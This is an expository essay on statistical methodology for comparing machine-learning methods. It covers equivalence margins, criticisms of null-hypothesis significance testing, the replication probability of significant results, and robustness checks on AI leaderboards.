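*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) used TOST to compare designs that route text through different parts of a language model. Five of ten pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the model's loss (its prediction error), and all ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03 or 0.05. To check that the test could detect a real difference, the researchers included a different kind of router, whose 90% interval ran from −0.041 to −0.025. This router failed the equivalence test at 0.03, as they intended, but it would pass at 0.05, so the equivalence of all ten pairs at that margin means little.

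Defenders of margins reply that every test involves a choice of this kind. *Time for a change* argues that the significance level has no practical meaning, while a user can judge whether one point of accuracy matters. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) gives the example of dice, which need to be much closer to fair for a casino than for a maker of board games. There is also some evidence that a margin improves decisions. In four evaluations of *BRIDGE* (2026), a rule for deciding whether to accept an updated model, the margin cut the rate of accepted false improvements by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points, and the reduction was significant in three.

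When there is no obvious practical standard for the margin, researchers can base it on something they have measured. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) sets its TOST margin at twice a tolerance estimated earlier in the study. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses three points on a 100-point quality scale, about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores, and also reports results for five and seven points. Any pair that is equivalent within three points is also equivalent within five or seven, so the wider margins cannot overturn a finding of equivalence. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses five points and also checks three and seven, of which only the three-point check could overturn its conclusion.

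*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026), which compares ways of finding and changing features inside language models, uses the Bayesian approach with a margin of 0.01. It requires a probability above 0.95 and leaves the remaining pairs unresolved.

A fixed margin also means different things on easy and hard datasets. In the C4.5 table, tuning raised the AUC on voting from 0.972 to 0.981, which removed 32% of the shortfall from a perfect score but counts as no difference under a margin of 0.01. On cmc, tuning raised the AUC from 0.628 to 0.661, a gain well above the margin that removed only 9% of the shortfall.

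*SELU* (2025), a benchmark of language models on software engineering text, instead sets the margin of the Bayesian signed-rank test to 0.1 times Cohen's d, calculated for each pair of models. But d is the observed difference divided by the standard deviation, so the margin grows with the difference being tested. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the margin is always half the observed difference.

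*Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models For Molecular Representation Learning* (2025) uses a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the probability that one method beats another. It defines the region of practical equivalence as a range of probabilities around 0.5 rather than a range of score differences. This makes the comparison less sensitive to dataset difficulty, but also to the size of each win.

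Another solution is to set a margin for each dataset and divide the paired difference by it, so that the region of practical equivalence runs from −1 to +1 on every dataset. If the margin is a tenth of the untuned version's shortfall from a perfect score, tuning C4.5 makes a practical difference on six datasets. A fixed margin of 0.01 also gives six, but with cmc instead of voting. Mushroom has no shortfall, so its margin is zero and its difference, also zero, has to count as a tie.

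## How much a conclusion should rest on these tests

In 2006, Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon and Friedman tests. The same year, Drummond argued in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* that the field already gave such tests too prominent a role. Demšar and three other researchers later argued in *Time for a change* that machine learning should abandon null hypothesis significance testing. The critics object to what a p-value measures, to a null hypothesis that is never exactly true, and to the effect of routine testing on research. They also object that a barely significant result would often not be significant if the experiment were repeated.

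### What a p-value leaves out

A researcher comparing two methods wants to know how likely it is that the new one is better and whether the improvement is large enough to matter. In a 2016 statement, the American Statistical Association warned that a p-value measures neither the probability that a hypothesis is true nor the size or importance of an effect. It also advised against basing a scientific conclusion only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

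*Time for a change*, by Benavoli, Corani, Demšar and Zaffalon, compares naive Bayes with AODE on one dataset at a time, using 100 cross-validation results and a t-test corrected for the overlap between training sets. The p-value was about 0.001 on both the ecoli and iris datasets, although the differences in accuracy covered a range of about 35 percentage points on ecoli and only seven on iris. On the hepatitis dataset, the p-value fell from 0.077 with 15 of the results to 0.048 with all 100. This made the difference significant at the 0.05 level, although the two classifiers differed by less than one percentage point.

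Defenders of tests accept these facts but see them as objections only to misreading p-values. An effect size and an interval supply what the p-value lacks. *Time for a change* describes the 2016 statement as one "against p-values", but the statement also affirmed that a p-value can indicate how incompatible the data are with a model. A task force convened by the association's president concluded in 2021 that tests remain important tools when researchers apply and interpret them properly. The Bayesian signed-rank test does give a probability, but someone has to choose its prior and margin.

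The reply is sound in principle but often fails in practice, since few students and researchers in the surveys could interpret a significant result correctly. The argument is therefore a strong reason to report the size of the difference before the p-value, but a much weaker reason to omit the p-value.

### A null hypothesis that is never true

Two different learning programs almost never have exactly the same accuracy. The critics conclude that the null hypothesis is false before anyone runs the experiment, so anyone with enough data can reject it, and doing so teaches nothing. Drummond adds that testing only for a gain does not help, because the gain may be arbitrarily small.

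One reply is that a rejection also shows which method is ahead, and in a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, the chance of rejecting in favor of the worse method is at most about 2.5%.

Researchers who compare methods across datasets hardly ever have enough data to detect a trivial difference. The paired differences in the C4.5 table have a standard deviation of 0.020. If tuning improved the AUC by only 0.001 on average, a t-test would need about 3,100 datasets to detect the gain in 80% of experiments. With 14 datasets, or even 142, such a small difference will seldom be significant unless it is extremely consistent.

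The critics have a stronger case when the units are test questions. Suppose that on 10% of questions, exactly one of two language models is right. A test on about 31,000 questions would then have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a percentage point, which many users would not care about. Fixing a margin in advance solves this problem better than lowering the significance level, which only raises the number of questions at which trivial gaps become significant.

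### Rigour that takes the place of better questions

Drummond also objected that papers with marginal improvements get published because the results are "statistically significant", while reviewers reject novel ideas for insufficient evaluation. He gave no count of either kind of paper, so this is an experienced researcher's impression. His complaint that researchers often tune their own method carefully but run older ones with default settings is more specific and easier to check. The resulting difference is real and may well be significant, but it comes from the tuning.

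Drummond wanted researchers to report confidence intervals, which would make it obvious that many gains are small, and to spend more time exploring where, when and why their algorithms work. He did not want another compulsory procedure in place of the test.

In *Warning* (2010), Drummond and Japkowicz present the argument as a debate between two voices, "Reform" and "Revision", because they could not agree on every point. "Reform" holds that statistical rigour has promoted delusion instead of preventing it. It cites Tom Mitchell's version spaces and Ryszard Michalski's AQ, two learning systems from the 1970s that probably had weaker validation than later ones but gave the field lasting ideas about what learning is. "Revision" replies that clever ideas often fail when tested. In language processing, for example, brute-force statistics outperformed systems modelled on how people think. It warns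 that without careful testing, researchers would waste years on programs that cannot do the task. It wants better statistical education, with tests chosen case by case.

Japkowicz has described an algorithm that she and a student designed for data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). By the standard evaluation procedure it was significantly better than existing methods, and it won a best paper award at a 2008 conference. The NIH would not consider it, because it was probably not truly better than the others. Japkowicz's *Classifier Evaluation* suggests that researchers kept using the standard procedure of accuracy, ten-fold cross-validation and a paired t-test because its critics had each attacked a different part of it, or because their advice was inconvenient. The overlap between training sets is a known flaw in that procedure, so the episode is weaker evidence against a valid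 test.

The history of benchmarks also partly supports the critics. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes how statisticians advised locking test data away, while machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet for repeated use by anyone. By the textbook, benchmarks should not have worked, yet deep learning advanced through them in the 2010s. But some of the gains were very large. In 2012, a neural network cut the error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest from about 26% to 15%, an improvement that was clear without a p-value. Tests matter most when the gap between two methods is a fraction of a percentage point, as it now is at the top of many leaderboards.

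The argument's weak point is its assumption that the test draws effort away from better questions. Researchers competed over the score table before tests were common, and they still do. If they dropped the test and kept the table, they would keep competing with one less check on their results.

### How often a significant result would come back

Berrar (2024), in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, estimates that an experiment with a p-value of 0.01 has about a 75% chance of giving a significant result again if repeated. In a survey he cites, 60% of 70 academic psychologists thought the chance was 99%.

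The reasoning is short. Suppose that a Wilcoxon test gives a z-score of 1.96, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. If that is also the average z-score that this experiment would give over many repeats, about half the repeats fall below 1.96 and are not significant. More generally, the probability that a repeat is significant in the same direction is

Φ[(z − 1.96)/s],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of the z-score from one repeat to the next. With s equal to 1, a p-value of 0.01 gives 73% and one of 0.003 gives 84%. Reaching 95% takes a p-value of about 0.0003.

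Berrar tested such estimates in four simulations. Two compared naive Bayes with a support vector machine, one over 20 synthetic datasets and the other over 44. The last two used ten-fold cross-validation with the corrected t-test. One of these compared a support vector machine with an identical copy that received the correct labels for a few per cent of the test examples. The other compared a support vector machine with a random forest as the number of input features rose from four to 30. Each simulation increased the difference between the classifiers in small steps, with 1,000 experiments at each step.

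When the typical p-value was at or just below 0.05, about half of the cross-validation experiments were significant (50% in one simulation and 45% in the other). About 95% were significant when the typical p-value was 0.0027, 0.0016, 0.0043 or 0.0025. Berrar therefore recommends aiming for a p-value of about 0.003.

That figure is probably too lenient for real benchmarks. A p-value of 0.003 gives 95% only if s is about 0.6. In the two simulations across datasets, each repeat drew new examples from the same 20 or 44 artificial problems. Another researcher would choose partly different datasets, which adds variation, and Berrar acknowledges that researchers might select datasets by different criteria. The 95% is also only the chance that a repeat passes the usual 0.05 level. If the repeat had to reach 0.003 as well, an original p-value of 0.003 would again give only about 50%.

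A single experiment also gives a very rough estimate of its chance of replication. If one method wins on 29 of 44 datasets, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.049, and the estimated chance of replication is 57%, with an interval from 2.5% to 99%. Berrar calls this interval too wide for any practical use.

Defenders of tests can answer that the chance of a significant repeat is the power of the experiment, as Berrar also points out. The p-value is a clue to the power but does not change it. In the earlier example of 12 datasets and a method that truly helps on 70% of problems, the power was 25%, so a quarter of repeats would be significant whatever p-value the first experiment gave. A stricter threshold lowers the power further: at 0.003 the method would have to win on all 12 datasets, which happens in 1.4% of experiments. Testing on more datasets would raise the power.

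Two experiments can also agree without both being significant. If the first gives a z-score of 2.1 and the second 1.8, both favour the same method by similar amounts, and combining them gives stronger evidence than either alone. Berrar's results are therefore evidence against treating a p-value below 0.05 as conclusive. A p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 is a reason to add datasets before concluding that one method is better.

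### What readers do without a test

Many result tables print the best score in each row in bold, however small its lead. Suppose a researcher compares five variants of a useless idea with four older methods, and all nine are equally good. By symmetry, the chance that one of the five variants has the best average is 5/9, or 56%. If the researcher instead tests all 20 comparisons between a variant and an older method and uses Holm's procedure, the chance of any false rejection is at most 5%.

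The calculation uses numbers the researcher already has, and a computer can check all 4,096 sign patterns for the C4.5 table in a fraction of a second. Gathering enough datasets or training runs to give the test some power takes much more work, but a researcher who skips the test needs them just as much, because the results are equally uncertain without it.

Even Drummond leaves room for using tests to guard against chance results. He quotes a remark that they may be most useful as a safeguard against over-interpreting large effects in small samples, though he calls this "a far cry" from their role in the field. A score table with 14 rows is a small sample, and this safeguard is most of what Demšar wanted from a test.

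Demšar warned that a failure to reject the null hypothesis means only that the data are insufficient, and that the result depends partly on the choice of test. He also wrote that test results should not determine whether a paper gets published, since an algorithm may have merits that no test can measure.

### Ten leaderboards

A difference can be statistically significant without supporting everything readers take a claim to mean. Oh examined the phrase "state of the art", which appeared in the abstracts of 29% of the papers accepted by six large AI conferences in 2025. A higher average does not establish that the new model's lead is meaningfully large, that it wins on most tasks or that it would still rank first without a few of them, though readers of such a claim may assume all three.

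Oh took the top 20 models on each leaderboard, or all 14 on the forecasting ones, and compared every pair. The model with the better average had to pass three checks:

- **Effect size.** The mean paired difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, which Oh calls Cohen's d, must exceed 0.2.
- **Win rate.** The model must win on more than 60% of the units, and a tie does not count as a win.
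- **Breakdown point.** This is the smallest share of units that someone would have to remove, starting with the model's best ones, before it lost its lead in the average. It must exceed 20%.

Tuned C4.5 passes all three criteria. Its effect size is 0.0155/0.0204, or 0.76, and its win rate is 10/14, or 71%. Removing its seven largest gains leaves a total lead of 0.005, and removing the eighth makes it negative, so the breakdown point is 8/14, or 57%.

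| Leaderboard | Units | Pairs with Wilcoxon p below 0.05 | Pairs that fail at least one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (exam questions) | 57 | 75% | 39% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 49% | 44% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 9% | 46% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 64% | 42% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 36% | 54% |
| TabArena, two classes | 30 | 44% | 61% |
| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 7% | 59% |
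| TabArena, numerical predictions | 13 | 38% | 58% |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasting), absolute error | 72 | 58% | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasting), squared error | 72 | 65% | 75% |

Across all ten tables, the better-scoring model fails at least one check in 891 of 1,702 pairs, or 52%. Failures are more common among the top models. On MMLU, the better-scoring model fails in 53% of pairs among the ten best models and 20% among the best 60. The ten tables come from seven projects, with three from TabArena and two from TSFM-Bench.

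The Wilcoxon test and the checks often give conflicting results. For squared error on TSFM-Bench, 59 of the 91 pairs were significant and 68 failed a check, so at least 36 significant pairs failed a check. On Open ASR, 17 of the 190 pairs were significant and 103 passed every check, so at least 86 pairs passed every check without a significant difference.

Part of the explanation is the number of units. With eight datasets, a model has to win on nearly all of them to reach significance. The 72 units of TSFM-Bench are 18 datasets at four forecasting horizons each, and Oh treats each horizon as independent. If a model that forecasts one series well a day ahead also tends to do so a week ahead, the p-values are too small and the 65% is too high. The three checks are much less sensitive to this, since copying every row four times would barely change the effect size, the win rate or the breakdown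 point.

With squared error, one badly predicted dataset can dominate the average. In 41 of the 91 pairs, the model with the better average won on no more than half of the units. Only 32 pairs were not significant, so at least nine of these 41 were significant. In those pairs, the Wilcoxon test may well have favoured the model with the worse average.

### What the three thresholds measure

When differences are roughly normally distributed, Oh's three checks are nearly the same check at three levels of strictness, although Oh presents them as separate properties. If the mean difference is d standard deviations, the win rate is Φ(d), which exceeds 60% when d is above 0.25. For the breakdown point, removing the largest 20% of the differences lowers their mean by 0.35 standard deviations, so a model's lead survives only if d is above 0.35.

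Under normality, the breakdown point always determines the outcome, and the effect-size check, with its threshold of 0.2, never does. The data roughly match this, with the breakdown point producing the most failures on eight of the ten leaderboards. The checks diverge when the distribution is skewed, so readers most need to see more than one of them in that case.

The thresholds are weakly justified. Cohen's value of 0.2 assumes a d that divides by the spread of scores within a group, but Oh divides by the spread of the paired differences, which is usually much smaller. On the C4.5 table, Oh's d is 0.76 and passes the check, while Cohen's would be about 0.1 and fail. Oh also writes that a d of 0.2 means a gap slightly larger than the variation across tasks, but it means a gap one fifth the size of that variation. This d also doesn't measure practical importance, since, like paired dominance,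 it can be large when every gain is tiny.

The 20% threshold for the breakdown point comes from robust statistics, where the term describes how much arbitrarily bad data an estimator can tolerate. By that definition the breakdown point of an ordinary average is practically zero, since one wild value can move it anywhere. Oh's version measures how much a particular lead depends on a model's best results, and the convention does not carry over. Oh does not claim that the thresholds are uniquely correct, and shows that lowering the win-rate threshold to 50% leaves between 35% and 75% of pairs failing on each leaderboard. (The main text says that the rates stay above 50% on all ten, which these figures contradict.)

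A more serious limitation is that chance alone can often satisfy these checks. When two models are equally good, one or the other wins on at least five of eight datasets 73% of the time, giving it a win rate above 60%. With eight normally distributed differences, the effect size exceeds 0.2 in about 59% of such comparisons, compared with about 9% for 72 independent units.

The same weakness affects Oh's argument that more tasks would not help. On MMLU, 30% of pairs failed a check when Oh used seven subjects and 39% failed when he used all 57, and he concludes that the instability comes from the variety of the subjects. But a small sample lets more pairs pass by luck. A model that truly wins on 55% of subjects can easily win on five of seven, but will seldom win on at least 60% of a very large number. Adding tasks does not broaden a narrow advantage, but it does make it easier to tell whether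 an advantage is narrow or broad.

The test guards against a lead produced by luck, and the win rate and breakdown point show how broad the lead is. Oh requires neither for publication, but wants the wording to match the evidence. If a method has the best average but loses on many tasks, the paper should use the wording "achieves lowest average error" or "ranks first on this benchmark", and should give the win rate beside the claim.

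### What papers do and what conferences ask for

Tests are more common than they were when Demšar surveyed ICML, but the share of papers that use none still ranges from 17% in recent work on rare classes to about 55% in software defect prediction. Oh states that most benchmarks also still omit statistical significance, citing a 2024 review, BetterBench.

Some of the pressure to run tests comes from reviewers. Berrar notes that some leading journals and conferences ask reviewers to check whether the authors ran a test. Conference checklists are usually broader. The 2025 checklist for NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, asked whether the paper reported error bars or other appropriate information about statistical significance. Authors could answer "yes" if they reported confidence intervals or tests for at least the experiments behind their main claims. They could also answer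 "no" if they gave a reason, such as the amount of computing required.

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist similarly asks for the number of runs and a measure of variation. REFORMS, a set of recommendations for scientists who use machine learning, asks for estimates of uncertainty and a justification of any test. None of the three checklists requires a significance test.

Error bars over random seeds can satisfy such a checklist without showing how a method would perform on new datasets, because the seeds vary only the training. Oh argues that current standards put replicability ahead of valid comparison. He proposes that submission forms also ask authors to describe how robust their conclusions are, and that reviewers compare the wording of a claim with the statistics in the paper. He takes the idea from medicine, where the CONSORT checklist has authors disclose how they ran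 a trial so that readers can judge the reported effect. He also asks reviewers to be cautious about demanding more baselines, since such requests push authors towards first-place rankings that may not hold up.
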